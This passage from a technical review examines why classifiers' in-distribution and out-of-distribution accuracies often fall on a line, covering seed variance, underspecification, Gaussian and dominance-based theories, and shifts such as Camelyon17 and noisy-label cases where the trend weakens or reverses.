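Reseeding barely changes accuracy on some shifts outside image classification. *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* (2023), which covers tabular data such as health and benefit records, repeated the whole training procedure, including the hyperparameter search, with new seeds for five kinds of model on three datasets. The confidence intervals for accuracy overlapped between repetitions, both ID and OOD, in all but four of 45 trials. This is a coarse check, because intervals can overlap even when two models differ, but it would have revealed a spread as large as the one on pixelated photos.

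The spread can also depend on the network. PACS is a benchmark of photos, paintings, cartoons and sketches of the same seven kinds of object. *An Empirical Study of Pre-trained Model Selection for Out-of-Distribution Generalization and Calibration* (2023) reports results for pretrained networks fine-tuned on PACS with three seeds each. ResNet-50 had a standard deviation of 0.19 points ID and 1.32 OOD, while ConvNeXt-small, a newer convolutional network, had standard deviations of 0.09 and 0.15. ResNet-152 varied slightly less OOD (0.52) than ID (0.64).

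Part of ResNet-50's sevenfold increase in spread comes from measuring accuracy in percentage points. Its accuracy was 96.5% ID and 82.8% OOD, and a percentage point corresponds to more probit units near 100%. In probit units, the spread roughly doubled, from 0.024 to 0.052. ConvNeXt-small's OOD spread was about 0.011 probit units, so it was much more consistent than ResNet-50 on either scale. However, three runs give only a rough estimate of a standard deviation, and the differences between the intermediate networks may be due to chance.

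The seed is also only one of the arbitrary choices in a pipeline, and models that differ only in seed may cover just a small part of the near-optimal set F*. The transformers that Ho and colleagues tested had nearly equal ID scores but OOD gaps of several points, and they differed in architecture. In *An Empirical Investigation into Benchmarking Model Multiplicity for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, Ganesh (2023) varied the seed, learning rate, batch size, data augmentation, optimizer and architecture across 65 classifiers trained to identify perceived gender in UTKFace, a collection of face photos. Their accuracies spanned 1.12 points on UTKFace and 3.51 points on FairFace, a different collection, and architecture affected the FairFace scores more than any other choice did.

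The classifiers could still lie close to a common line despite that threefold widening. Their ID accuracies ran from 92.05% to 93.17%, a range of 0.08 probit units. At an accuracy of 75%, for example, 0.08 units would cover 2.5 percentage points. A line with a slope of 1 might therefore account for much of the 3.51-point range, depending on how accurate the classifiers were on FairFace.

Ganesh found a still wider range within subgroups. On UTKFace, accuracy for older Asian people ranged from 88.46% to 98.08% across the 65 classifiers. Small groups exaggerate such ranges, though. These percentages match 46 and 51 correct answers out of 52, so the gap may be only five photos. For Asian people as a whole, he reports a range of 3.24 points, and the seed mattered more than any hyperparameter. As with the missed rhinos, such differences needn't move a classifier off the line for overall accuracy.

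### When seeds lead to different solutions

In most of these examples, the runs are spread around an average, but sometimes they divide into groups, which is harder to dismiss as noise. *Deep Neural Networks Can Learn Generalizable Same-Different Visual Relations* (2023) fine-tuned two versions of CLIP five times each to judge whether two shapes in an image are the same, then tested them on unfamiliar kinds of shape. In the best configuration of each version, most runs did well on all three OOD test sets, but two runs of one version and one run of the other did substantially worse on all three.

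Every run of a given version started from the same pretrained weights, so the runs differed only in the order of the training examples. Most likely, some orders led the network to learn a general rule about sameness, while others led it to learn a rule tied to the training shapes. Unlike the chance differences among Jordan's ImageNet networks, this difference carried over from one test set to the next. The task is artificial and the number of runs small, but the pattern fits D'Amour and colleagues' definition of underspecification.

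The largest spread is in certified robustness, which accuracy doesn't measure. A classifier is certifiably robust on an input if a mathematical proof shows that no small perturbation can change its prediction. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) reports that the share of such inputs had a standard deviation of 28.8 points across ten seeds, with 83 points between the best and the worst. The correlation between seeds' results on one set of test data and another was 0.963 on one dataset but 0.455 on the other, so a seed that did well on one set didn't reliably do well on another. Since no natural shift was involved, the result doesn't count against accuracy-on-the-line, but it does show that two runs with matching accuracy can differ in other respects.

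### Comparing single runs

Residual spread can make a comparison of two methods under a shift unreliable when each method is trained only once. The difference between two runs has a standard deviation √2 times that of one run. For the ResNet-50 figures, the standard deviation of the difference is about 0.3 points on ObjectNet and 3.4 points on the most severe pixelation. A two-point lead would be convincing on ObjectNet but could easily be luck on the pixelated photos, no matter how many photos the test set contained.

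*Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) proposes a correction for comparing models in medical imaging. An earlier analysis had estimated that 86% of classification papers in the field had more than a 5% probability of falsely claiming to outperform a rival method. The usual calculation covers only the uncertainty due to the limited number of test images. The correction adds a term for variation between seeds, so a new method needs a larger lead before its developers can call it better. Averaging over several seeds also helps, but it only shows which method is better on average, whereas a hospital installs one particular model.

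### Will larger models settle the matter?

Larger models trained on more data tend to be more accurate on shifted data as well, but D'Amour and colleagues do not expect this to make underspecification fade. They suggest that the underspecified aspects of a model's behaviour may make up a growing share of the improvement in OOD accuracy that is still possible.

As OOD accuracy rises, choosing the right seed could matter less in absolute terms but more relative to the remaining error, even if models stayed exactly as close to the line in probit units. The residual spread in the worked example is 0.03 probit units. At 50% OOD accuracy, this amounts to 1.2 percentage points, or 2.4% of the remaining error. At 90%, it amounts to only 0.53 points, but that is 5.3% of the 10 points of error that remain.

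On PACS, however, the spread between seeds was a smaller share of the remaining OOD errors for the more accurate network, at 2.0% for ConvNeXt-small and 7.7% for ResNet-50. Better networks can apparently also be more consistent, at least on this benchmark and with three runs each. Whether the share grows as accuracy rises depends on how fast the residual spread shrinks, which an R² computed across varied models doesn't measure.

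## Why would a line appear at all?

Classical theory doesn't predict a line. Its standard results, the domain adaptation bounds mentioned earlier, only limit the gap between ID and OOD accuracy to some distance between the two distributions. One common distance is total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to the same event. Later versions use smaller distances, which consider only the events that the classifiers can pick out. But as Miller and colleagues point out, all these bounds give a band around the diagonal where the two accuracies are equal. The bounds can predict OOD accuracy precisely only when it is nearly equal to ID accuracy, whereas the observed points fall close to lines that are well away from the diagonal.

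CIFAR-10.1 illustrates how loose the bounds are. The weakest classifier in the summary by Recht and colleagues lost 12.5 points, so the distance must be at least 0.125. For the strongest classifier, with an ID accuracy of 98.4%, a bound of that size allows any OOD accuracy from 85.9% up. Its actual OOD accuracy was 95.5%. The bound is loose because it must hold for every possible classifier, including one designed to fail on the new photos. Deriving a line requires further assumptions about the data, the shift or the models.

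### One number per model

The simplest theory of this kind appears in *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?* It treats the old and new test sets as mixtures of easy and hard photos, in different proportions, and assumes that a classifier's accuracy on the easy photos is a linear function of its accuracy on the hard ones. Suppose every classifier's error rate on easy photos is a fifth of its error rate on hard ones, and the share of hard photos rises from 10% in the old test set to 20% in the new one. A classifier with an error rate of e on hard photos has an overall error rate of 0.28e on the old test set and 0.36e on the new one. The error rate grows by a factor of about 1.29 whatever e is, so all the classifiers lie on one line.

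Recht and colleagues later replaced the two groups with a continuous scale. Each photo has a difficulty τ, normally distributed with mean m and standard deviation s, and each model has a single number called its skill. The model classifies a photo correctly with probability Φ(skill − τ). Averaging over all the photos gives

Φ⁻¹(accuracy) = (skill − m) / √(s² + 1).

On the probit scale, accuracy is therefore a linear function of skill on any test set, so the accuracies on two test sets are linear functions of each other. If the new photos are harder on average but vary equally in difficulty, the slope is 1 and every model drops by the same number of probit units, as the CIFAR-10 models roughly did. If the new photos vary more, the slope is below 1.

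Recht and colleagues say that this single-skill account shouldn't be seen as the true explanation. It also rules out underspecification by assumption, because two models with the same ID accuracy must have the same skill, and so the same accuracy on every other test set. Jordan's reseeded networks broke this rule slightly, since they differed more on sketches than on ordinary photos. We still need to explain why a single number nearly determines a model's accuracy on every test set.

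### Two clouds of points

Miller and colleagues derive a line without assigning skills to models. They consider two equally common classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1. Each input x is a list of d numbers. The inputs of each class form a Gaussian cloud with standard deviation σ in every direction, centred on a vector μ for one class and on −μ for the other. A linear classifier with weight vector θ computes the weighted sum θᵀx and predicts the class from its sign.

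The prediction is correct when y × θᵀx is positive. This quantity is normally distributed with mean θᵀμ and standard deviation σ‖θ‖, where ‖θ‖ is the length of θ. The probability that it is positive is

accuracy = Φ( θᵀμ / (σ‖θ‖) ).

The probit transform undoes Φ and leaves the fraction in brackets. In this setting, the probit scale therefore measures the distance from the centre of a class to the decision boundary, in standard deviations of the noise.

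The shift moves the centre from μ to αμ + βΔ and changes the noise from σ to γσ. The factor α strengthens or weakens the original signal, and Δ is a random direction of length 1. Putting the new values into the formula gives

OOD probit = (α/γ) × ID probit + (β/(γσ)) × cosine of the angle between θ and Δ.

The first term is a line with slope α/γ, the same for every classifier. The second term is the classifier's deviation from that line. If β is zero, every linear classifier lies exactly on the line, however its weights were chosen. Baek, Raghunathan and Kolter (2025) stress this difference in *Theory of Agreement-on-the-Line in Linear Models and Gaussian Data*: the fit is perfect for shifts that only change the scale, but for other shifts it becomes perfect only as the number of dimensions grows.

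The deviation shrinks because two random directions in a high-dimensional space are almost always nearly perpendicular. The cosine of the angle between them is typically about 1/√d. Miller and colleagues' Theorem 1 makes this precise. With probability at least 1 − δ, the deviation is at most

(β/(γσ)) × √( 2 log(2/δ) / d ).

Miller and colleagues used a slope of 0.7 in a simulation. A classifier with 90% ID accuracy has a probit score of 1.28. Multiplying by 0.7 gives 0.90, which corresponds to an OOD accuracy of 81.5%. If β/(γσ) is 1 and δ is 5%, the theorem guarantees only that the OOD accuracy is between about 73% and 88% in 100 dimensions. In 100,000 dimensions, it guarantees that the accuracy is within about a quarter of a percentage point of 81.5%.

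The guarantee weakens slowly as the number of classifiers grows. To cover N of them at once, Miller and colleagues replace log(2/δ) with log(2N/δ), so going from one classifier to 3,000 less than doubles the permitted deviation. In their simulation with 100,000 dimensions, logistic and ridge regression followed the predicted line. Nearest-neighbour classifiers and random forests did too, although they aren't linear and the theorem doesn't cover them.

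Real photos have many pixels but may vary in far fewer directions. LeJeune, Liu and Heckel (2024), in *Monotonic Risk Relationships under Distribution Shifts for Regularized Risk Minimization*, examined the 512 features that an object detector computes just before its final prediction. The 100 most important directions accounted for about 96% of the variance. If the effective dimension of a problem is in the hundreds, a random shift could leave deviations of several points, much larger than those on the re-created test sets.

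The theorem's line also has no offset, meaning that it always passes through the point where both accuracies are 50%. The ratio of the OOD probit to the ID probit should therefore be the same for all models. Among the CIFAR-10 models, the ratio is 0.58 for the weakest and 0.79 for the strongest. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which covers two classes rather than CIFAR-10's ten, but it leaves the theorem unable to account for the best-known line. The skill model fits that line better, although it assumes more.

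### A shift aimed at one model

The key assumption in Theorem 1 is that the direction of the shift is independent of the trained classifier. If Δ is random, training on ID data alone satisfies this assumption, because the data contain no information about Δ. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour et al.) analyses what happens when the assumption fails.

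The random-feature model has one hidden layer. Its first set of weights, W, stays random, and training adjusts only the second set. When the model has at least as many hidden units as training examples, many choices of the second set fit the data perfectly, and the pipeline picks the one with the smallest weights. The model predicts a number, and its risk is its average squared error.

D'Amour and colleagues let the numbers of training examples, hidden units and input dimensions all grow in fixed proportion. Two networks with independent draws of W then have indistinguishable ID risk, but their learned functions are almost as different as that level of risk allows. D'Amour and colleagues then add the same small vector to every test input, choosing it with knowledge of one network's W. That network's risk roughly triples, while the risk of an independently drawn network barely changes. Simulations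 with 80 input dimensions, averaged over 50 repetitions, match the calculation.

The same geometry produces both this result and Theorem 1, although they look like opposites. Two linear classifiers can each have 90% ID accuracy and nearly perpendicular weight vectors when each picks up only a small part of the available signal. Suppose α/γ is 1 and β/(γσ) is 0.5. If an opponent points Δ directly away from the first classifier's weights, the cosine is −1, the classifier's probit score falls from 1.28 to 0.78, and its accuracy falls to 78%. The second classifier stays near 90%. A random Δ would be nearly perpendicular to both weight vectors, so both classifiers would stay near 90%.

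Much weaker targeting is enough to break the line. In their simulation, Miller and colleagues tried an alignment of only −0.03 with one classifier, about ten times the size of a typical chance alignment in 100,000 dimensions. This disrupted the trend substantially, most of all for the targeted classifier.

Random-feature models can also produce an exact line. In *Overparameterization Improves Robustness to Covariate Shift in High Dimensions*, Tripuraneni, Adlam and Pennington study these models under covariate shift, in which the inputs change but the rule connecting them to the labels doesn't. Their shifts change how much the inputs vary in each direction and don't depend on any network's random weights. In the high-dimensional limit, OOD squared error is an exact linear function of ID squared error as the number of hidden units increases.

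The slope depends on the kind of shift. Hard shifts put more of the variation into directions in which the training inputs varied little. Their slope is at least 1, so OOD error improves at least as much as ID error. For easy shifts, the slope is at most 1. Tripuraneni and colleagues compare this with ImageNet results, where the slope was 1.37 on greyscale photos and 0.95 on photos that annotators had readily agreed on. However, the theory covers squared error rather than accuracy, and the line is exact only when there are more hidden units than training examples and no penalty on large weights. With fewer hidden units, the relationship is clearly curved.

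So a pipeline can be underspecified and still produce a line, provided the shift is unrelated to how its models differ. That is a sensible starting assumption for natural shifts, since people don't choose hospitals or camera sites by inspecting a network's weights. But a natural shift can still affect features that training leads models to use. If every classifier is equally aligned with Δ, the second term of Miller and colleagues' formula is the same for all of them, and the line moves up or down but remains a line. If their alignments differ, classifiers with equal ID accuracy spread out vertically. In the formula, this residual spread is the variation in alignment multiplied by β/(γσ), so it can be small either because the models are alike in the relevant direction or because the shift hardly moves the data in that direction.

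### How the line breaks

Extra training data can raise OOD accuracy by breaking the independence assumption. Miller and colleagues added 50 or 100 examples from a third distribution, related to the shifted one, to the training data of logistic regression models. The examples carried information about Δ, so the weights tended to align with it. OOD accuracy rose and ID accuracy fell. For each amount of extra data, the models appeared to follow a separate rough line, although the theorem doesn't guarantee one. Pretraining on a large, varied collection of photos could lift a network above the usual line in the same way.

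A change in the shape of the noise can also break the line, even without an adversary or extra data. So far, the noise has been equally strong in every direction. Suppose instead that one feature is strong but noisy, with a class mean of 1.28 and a noise variance of 1, while another is weak but clean, with a mean of 0.128 and a variance of 0.01. A classifier that uses either feature alone has an ID accuracy of 90%. Adding noise with a variance of 0.25 to both features lowers accuracy to 87% for the classifier that uses the strong feature and to 60% for the one that uses the weak feature.

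The held-out test can't tell these two classifiers apart, so this is underspecification in miniature. In Miller and colleagues' general formula, added noise of variance s² divides a classifier's probit score by

√( 1 + s²‖θ‖² / θᵀΣθ ),

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the original noise, which records its strength in each direction. If the original noise is equally strong everywhere, the divisor is the same for all classifiers and the line survives. Otherwise, the divisor is largest for classifiers that put large weights on faint, clean features. A penalty on the squared weights discourages this, and in the simulation the models with the best OOD accuracy were those with a stronger penalty of this kind. If the shift multiplies the noise by the same factor in every direction, whatever its original shape, the line holds again. Miller and colleagues' experiments with different kinds of noise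 on CIFAR-10 photos are consistent with this prediction.

A shift can make a feature point to the wrong class rather than just weaken it. Teney and colleagues describe a background that accompanies one class in the training data and another class after the shift. Suppose a bird's shape and its background are equally informative in the training data, each with a mean of 1 and a noise variance of 1, and the shift reverses the background's association with the class. A classifier that ignores the background gets 84% on both distributions. Giving the background half the weight of the shape raises ID accuracy to 91% but lowers OOD accuracy to 67%. With equal weights, the figures are 92% and 50%. The line now slopes downward because the shift reverses a feature that improves ID accuracy. Teney and colleagues call this misspecification and expect it under larger shifts, which tend to make more features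 misleading.

### Models that make the same mistakes

Mania and Sra's *Why do classifier accuracies show linear trends under distribution shift?* relies on the assumption, mentioned earlier, that a weaker model is seldom right where a stronger one is wrong. It doesn't require Gaussian data or linear classifiers. The dominance probability of a pair of models is the share of photos that the weaker model gets right and the stronger one gets wrong. If it is zero for every pair, Mania and Sra call the models ordered, which means that each model gets right everything that the weaker ones do, and possibly more.

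Suppose three ordered models have ID accuracies of 60%, 70% and 80%. The second model correctly classifies 10% of the photos that the first gets wrong, and the third adds another 10%. On new data, the differences in accuracy depend only on how common those two groups of photos are. If each group shrinks to 8%, the OOD accuracies rise in equal steps of 8 points, and the three models lie on a line. If the first group grows to 40% and the second disappears, the accuracies could be 50%, 90% and 90%, which is far from a line.

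The second condition is therefore that such groups must not change too unevenly. For any three models, a photo has eight possible patterns of right and wrong answers. Mania and Sra ignore the patterns in which all three are right or all three are wrong, since these move all the accuracies equally. For the other six, they require that

(1 − δ₁) × old frequency − ν₁ ≤ new frequency ≤ (1 + δ₂) × old frequency + ν₂.

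They measured these limits with 66 ImageNet models, and every pattern satisfied them with δ₁ = 0.31, δ₂ = 0.38, ν₁ = 0.005 and ν₂ = 0.008. A pattern seen in 10% of the original photos would then appear in between 6.4% and 14.6% of the ImageNet-V2 photos. The dominance probabilities were all below 9%, and 76% of them were below 5%.

The table applies these limits to the three models in the example. The last column contains the vertical distance between the second model and a line through the other two.

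| How the models' errors overlap | Limits on the shift | Distance from the line (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordered | As measured on ImageNet | At most 5.5 |
| Dominance probabilities up to 5% | As measured on ImageNet | At most 8.4 |
| Independent errors | As measured on ImageNet | Can reach 16.3 |
| Ordered | None | Can reach 20 |

Similar models and a mild shift are both necessary for the guarantee. Neither condition is enough by itself.

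However, the guarantee is loose compared with the actual results. A line through the ImageNet-V2 accuracies on the probit scale came within one point of every model's accuracy. The guarantee is also weak for models that are nearly tied. If two models have equal ID accuracy and each is right on a different 5% of the photos, the ImageNet limits allow their accuracies on the new data to differ by about six points. For CIFAR-10, the limits are wider still, with δ₂ = 1.7, so the guarantee is poor. Mania and Sra note that the high value is needed only for rare patterns, and that their argument can tolerate some violations.

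They also doubt that the probit scale has any special status. For the ImageNet models, a straight line had an R² of 0.998 on the probit scale and 0.988 on the raw percentage scale, where a line in two straight pieces reached 0.997. Their conditions allow a gently bending trend, and they suggest that the probit scale may fit so well only because of how much the trend for these models happens to bend. But in the Gaussian theories, the probit scale follows from the shape of the data. The ImageNet results can't settle the matter, since the probit line and the two-piece line fit them almost equally well.

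### Many architectures, one line

LeJeune and colleagues come closer to ordinary training than Theorem 1 does. They analyse linear models that minimize average loss plus a penalty on squared weights, with Gaussian inputs and a covariate shift. As the numbers of examples and dimensions grow together, the trained weights become a mixture of the true rule and random noise. The ID error then depends only on the proportions of that mixture, and so does the OOD error. If the new data contain no directions missing from the training data, the two errors are related by

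tan(π × OOD error) = √r × tan(π × ID error),

where r measures how far the shift emphasizes directions that matter little to the true rule, which the model has learned poorly. When r is 4, 90% ID accuracy becomes 81.7% and 95% becomes 90.2%. After taking logarithms, this is a straight line with a slope of 1 on a scale that closely resembles a probit scale.

The curve stays the same whatever the training set size, penalty strength or training loss, and even if some training labels are wrong. This matches Miller and colleagues' finding that such choices move a model along the line rather than off it. But if researchers evaluate the models by logistic loss, which also takes confidence into account, a lower ID loss no longer guarantees a lower OOD loss. Replacing the penalty on squared weights with one on their absolute values also breaks the relationship for some shifts.

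The penalty also matters when the new data contain directions that the training data lacked. In Cohen-Wang and colleagues' analysis, the weights for these directions stayed random, whereas the penalty in LeJeune and colleagues' models pushes them to zero. All the models then ignore the new directions and make the same unavoidable errors, which lowers every model's accuracy without adding any spread.

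These results assume a fixed set of features. A neural network's last layer is a linear model, but the features it receives differ between architectures and change during training. LeJeune and colleagues therefore expect different architectures to follow different curves. They trained seven networks to classify handwritten digits as even or odd, then tested them on a harder set of digits. The theory fitted six of them well, each with its own curve, but not ResNet50. Yet deep networks, random forests and nearest-neighbour classifiers all shared a single line in Miller and colleagues' experiments on CIFAR-10. The newer theory explains why one family of models would follow a curve, but not why such different families would follow the same one.

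Similar errors would explain a shared line, but Mania and Sra don't know whether the similarity comes from the training data, the types of model or something else. Their conditions also don't help much with forecasting, because checking how the patterns of right and wrong answers have changed requires labelled photos from the new distribution, and anyone who has those can measure OOD accuracy directly. The Gaussian theories are limited in a similar way because nobody knows how to estimate α, β and γ from two collections of photos. Miller and colleagues say that an ideal theory would explain exactly why artificial fog preserves the trend on CIFAR-10 while simple random noise does not. They suggest that future work classify shifts by the process that generates them.

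## On which shifts does the trend weaken, vanish or reverse?

Miller and colleagues reported three exceptions to the trend in the same paper that established it: tumour slides from a new hospital, some artificial corruptions of CIFAR-10 photos, and an early version of the camera-trap benchmark. Later work found other shifts on which models with higher ID accuracy tend to have lower OOD accuracy.

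### Tumour slides from a new hospital

Camelyon17-WILDS consists of small square patches cut from microscope slides of lymph nodes. The model predicts whether the centre of a patch contains tumour tissue. About 302,000 training patches come from 30 slides at three hospitals. The ID test uses other patches from the same slides. The OOD test uses about 85,000 patches from ten slides at another hospital, which stains and scans its tissue differently. Half the patches in each set contain tumour, so guessing gives 50% accuracy.

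R² was 0.40 across the whole collection. Range restriction can't explain the weak correlation, since OOD accuracy ranged from about 50% to 95% among models with 95% ID accuracy.

Miller and colleagues then changed the training in several ways and also averaged each model's accuracy over ten seeds.

| Training | R², single runs | R², averages of ten seeds |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, to convergence | 0.40 | 0.39 |
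| Stopped early, using ID validation data | – | 0.77 |
| Stopped early, using separate OOD validation data | – | 0.46 |
| Pretrained on ImageNet | 0.05 | 0.14 |
| Random colour changes to the training patches | 0.77 | 0.95 |

Averaging over ten runs should cut the variance due to the seed to a tenth. With standard training, averaging left R² almost unchanged, so most of the scatter must come from differences between kinds of model. Pretraining on ImageNet didn't raise R² either, although the pretrained models' very low R² could be partly due to range restriction if their ID accuracies were similar.

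The colour changes imitated the differences in staining between hospitals. They raised average OOD accuracy considerably and brought the models much closer to a line. We would expect this if the original pipeline was underspecified, because the changes train the model to ignore the exact colour of the stain, and three hospitals' slides alone don't. Most of the remaining scatter seems to come from the seed, because averaging over seeds raised R² again, to 0.95. However, all the models trained this way had fairly high ID accuracy, so we don't know whether weaker ones would follow the same line.

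### When the test set repeats itself

The ten OOD slides came from one hospital, so their patches resemble one another. A model that handles the stain on one slide badly can misclassify thousands of patches at once, which makes the measured accuracy much less precise than it would be with 85,000 independent patches.

Miller and colleagues tested whether repeated images could break a trend, using photos of aeroplanes and cats. They took a limited number of photos per class from CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-10.2 and added altered copies until each test set had 10,000 images. The linear fit was very poor with one or two originals per class and much better with 100 or 500, with R² rising from 0.66 to 0.94. Repetition in the training set weakened the fit less. R² was still 0.89 for models trained on copies of just two photos per class.

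The simulation shows that repetitive test data can produce a scatter like the one on Camelyon17, but it doesn't establish that repetition caused the scatter there. More slides from the same hospital might not help much, since they would share that hospital's staining protocol.

Repeated images can also make the ID test less informative. Camera traps take photos in bursts, and version 1.0 of the iWildCam benchmark assigned photos to the training and ID test sets at random, so near-identical frames of one animal could end up in both. Fine-tuned models all scored high on that ID test but varied widely on new cameras, so their results formed a nearly vertical line. Version 2.0 splits the photos by date. The earlier table used this version, and its fine-tuned models had an R² of 0.881. Both versions separate cameras for the OOD test in the same way. Miller and colleagues also changed some training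 settings between the two experiments, but they are confident that the new ID split is the main cause of the difference.

A vertical line can be a sign of underspecification, but it can also appear because models can score well on the ID test by memorising, so the test no longer separates good models from bad ones. Camelyon17 may have some of this weakness, since its ID test patches come from the training slides.

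### Two kinds of noise

CIFAR-10-C applies 19 kinds of corruption to the CIFAR-10 test photos. For eight of them, including fog, snow, frost and defocus blur, the linear fit had an R² of about 0.94 or more. Gaussian noise had one of the weakest fits. In its usual isotropic form, this noise changes every pixel independently and by the same typical amount.

The Gaussian theory described earlier predicts that isotropic noise breaks the line, while noise with the same covariance as the data preserves it. Neighbouring pixels in a photo tend to have similar colours, so noise with matched covariance forms smooth blotches instead of static. Miller and colleagues tested one collection of models on both kinds of noise at similar strength and found an R² of 0.44 for the isotropic noise and 0.93 for the matched noise.

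We therefore can't tell from a shift's strength alone whether the line will hold. The result is also one of the few cases in which researchers used a theory to predict a change that would restore a broken line. But it doesn't explain why many corruptions gave a straighter trend on ImageNet photos than on CIFAR-10 photos, which Miller and colleagues can't explain either.

### Four patterns in 172 pairs of datasets

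In *Assaying Out-Of-Distribution Generalization in Transfer Learning*, Wenzel, Simon-Gabriel and colleagues (2022) looked for the trend on many more shifts. They fine-tuned more than 31,000 networks on 36 datasets, using nine architectures pretrained on ImageNet. They fine-tuned some networks on a full dataset and others on only 100 or 10 images per class. Pairing datasets that share labels gave 172 combinations of an ID and an OOD test.

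Only some pairs of training and test domains produced a rising line, for example when networks trained on clip art were tested on sketches. Networks trained on the sketches in PACS and tested on its photos formed a vertical line, with almost perfect ID accuracy and widely varying OOD accuracy. Wenzel and colleagues read this as underspecification. Networks trained on infographics and tested on quick doodles formed a flat line, because all of them failed on the doodles. Some other pairs, including two camera-trap locations, showed no clear trend.

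Wenzel and colleagues found that the order of the models looked largely random from one pair of datasets to the next. This resembles Jordan's finding that a seed that does well on one shift is generally no better on another. Wenzel and colleagues use their result to argue that an easy ID test can't be the only cause of the vertical lines. If it were, the better architectures should do best on every OOD dataset. This is a good argument against the idea that an easy test merely hides a general difference in quality. It doesn't rule out an easy ID test combined with strengths specific to each shift, but ID accuracy would still be a poor guide in that case.

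None of the 172 pairs showed a falling line. Wenzel and colleagues reported no trade-off between accuracy and robustness, and concluded that maximizing ID accuracy remains a good way to maximize OOD accuracy. Among the measures they could compute from a single dataset, ID error predicted OOD error best, ahead of calibration and resistance to adversarial attacks. Accuracy on a different shifted dataset predicted OOD error better still and added a good deal of information, so a stress test is useful even when it doesn't use the exact shift the model will face.

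### The inverse trend that pooling hides

Teney and colleagues dispute both the finding and the advice. They used Camelyon17, as Wenzel and colleagues had, and started from ten DenseNet-121 convolutional networks that the benchmark's makers had trained with different seeds. They froze all but the last layer of each network, then retrained that layer for one to ten passes through the data, with ten new seeds for each number of passes. This gave 1,000 ordinary ERM models.

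They also trained 24,000 deliberately diverse models by retraining the last layer in groups of 24 copies. Each group minimized

classification loss + 10 × sum over pairs of copies of (gradient of one · gradient of the other).

A copy's gradient shows which features would change its prediction most. The second term is large when two copies respond to the same features, so minimizing it pushes the copies towards different features.

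For several of the ten networks, the diverse models' OOD accuracy rose with ID accuracy up to a point, then fell as ID accuracy kept rising. The ordinary models covered only a small part of this range, but within nearly every network their OOD accuracy also fell as more training raised their ID accuracy.

Pooling the networks hides this pattern. Suppose that, with more training, one network goes from 96% ID and 82% OOD to 97% and 81%, while another goes from 96% and 89% to 97% and 88%. Each loses a point OOD for every point it gains ID. A plot of only the final versions shows two models at 97% ID with OOD accuracies of 81% and 88%, which looks like a vertical line. When Teney and colleagues kept only the ordinary models trained for ten passes from their own data and plotted all ten networks together, they got a vertical line like those of Wenzel and colleagues.

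Selecting models by ID accuracy removes the evidence in the same way. Wenzel and colleagues used four combinations of learning rate and training length, chosen to include the best performers for each architecture. Teney and colleagues also cite Spawrious, a benchmark for spurious features. Its makers tuned every method for maximum ID performance and found no correlation between ID and OOD performance. All the methods scored 98–99% ID, so a trend in either direction would have been very hard to see.

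### Are the diverse models artificial?

Teney and colleagues trained each classifier with a penalty for resembling 23 others, which is not normal practice, and chose the penalty's strength because it gave a wide range of ID accuracies. Accuracy-on-the-line is a claim about ordinarily trained models, so the diverse models can't refute it. But they show that the same last layer, on the same features, can gain OOD accuracy while losing ID accuracy.

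The ordinary models are better evidence, but the effect in them is small. In Teney and colleagues' close-up plots, which use a separate OOD validation set, each network's models span only about two points on either axis, while the networks differ from one another by up to about eight points OOD. An unlucky pretraining seed could therefore lose several times as much as training too long, which would lose a point or two.

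Teney and colleagues later added five datasets, without using the diversity penalty, and reported inverse patterns to varying degrees on four of them:

- Sorting the abstracts of scientific preprints into 172 subjects, with older papers for training and newer ones for testing, gave a clear trade-off, both between training methods and within each one.
- Waterbirds, a synthetic dataset that pairs birds with misleading backgrounds, also gave inverse patterns. The OOD score was accuracy on the worst combination of bird and background.
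- On CivilComments, a dataset of toxic and harmless online comments, the trade-off was pronounced when the whole language model was fine-tuned and minimal when only a last layer was.
- Predicting the sex of people in yearbook portraits from different periods gave a mostly rising trend, with a small trade-off among the most accurate models.
- Predicting hospital readmissions gave a mostly rising trend, and choosing a model by ID performance cost very little.

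These results are evidence that the inverse trend doesn't depend on the diversity penalty, but some are stronger than others. The preprint abstracts are the most persuasive case, since the shift is just the passage of time. Waterbirds is less surprising because its makers built in the misleading backgrounds. Several plots also mix ERM models with models trained by methods that rebalance the data, and the one-point conjecture doesn't cover the latter. Many of the points are also checkpoints from the same training run, so they aren't independent.

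Teney and colleagues don't claim that inverse trends are common. In the first version of their paper, which covered only Camelyon17, they write that they didn't pick the dataset for its unusual results and don't know how often such trends occur. A few real cases are enough for their argument. If a falling trend is possible, researchers who keep only the models with the best ID accuracy have assumed a rising trend and can no longer test that assumption. Teney and colleagues recommend tracking several measures, including performance on more than one distribution.

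Their theory also shows that a feature can cause a trade-off even if its relationship to the correct answer doesn't reverse. Suppose a regression model that uses only reliable features has a squared error of 1 on both distributions. Now add a feature that equals the correct answer plus noise with a variance of 1. The best ID model gives it half the weight, and its ID error falls to 0.5. If the variance of the noise rises to 9 under the shift, the same model's OOD error is 2.5. The feature's weight still has the right sign, but it is too large for the noisier OOD data.

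### Memorised mistakes

Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, describe another way a falling trend can arise. It requires some wrong training labels, a model that fits every label, including the wrong ones, and many features that are irrelevant to the task (nuisance features).

Suppose one feature reveals the true class and 299 others are random. A mislabelled example contradicts the informative feature, so the model can fit it only by giving weight to some of the random ones. These weights do little harm on ID data, where the random features average out. But a shift that moves many of them in the direction that lowers the correct class's score can change the prediction. If 100 random features have weights of 0.05 and each moves by 0.25 in that direction, the score drops by 100 × 0.05 × 0.25 = 1.25, enough to reverse any decision with a smaller margin.

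Their theorem covers linear classifiers. Let k be the number of nuisance features in use, with weights between τ and M in size. Let γ be the average movement against the classifier, weighted by the size of the weights, and σ the random variation in each feature's movement. If no positive score exceeds C, and C is below kτγ, the shift reverses a positive prediction with a probability of at least

1 − exp( −k(τγ − C/k)² / (2σ²M²) ).

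The bound approaches 1 as k grows, so a classifier that spreads its memorised mistakes over more features is more vulnerable.

When labels are noisy, more training data can lower OOD accuracy. If 20% of the labels are wrong, 300 examples contain about 60 mistakes and 3,000 contain about 600, and the model is trained to fit them all. In simulations with 300 features, larger noisy training sets raised ID accuracy because the model learned the informative feature better, but lowered OOD accuracy because it also put more weight on nuisance features. Without label noise, both accuracies rose. Miller and colleagues' finding that extra data moves a model up the line may therefore depend on reasonably clean labels, or on models that don't memorise wrong labels.

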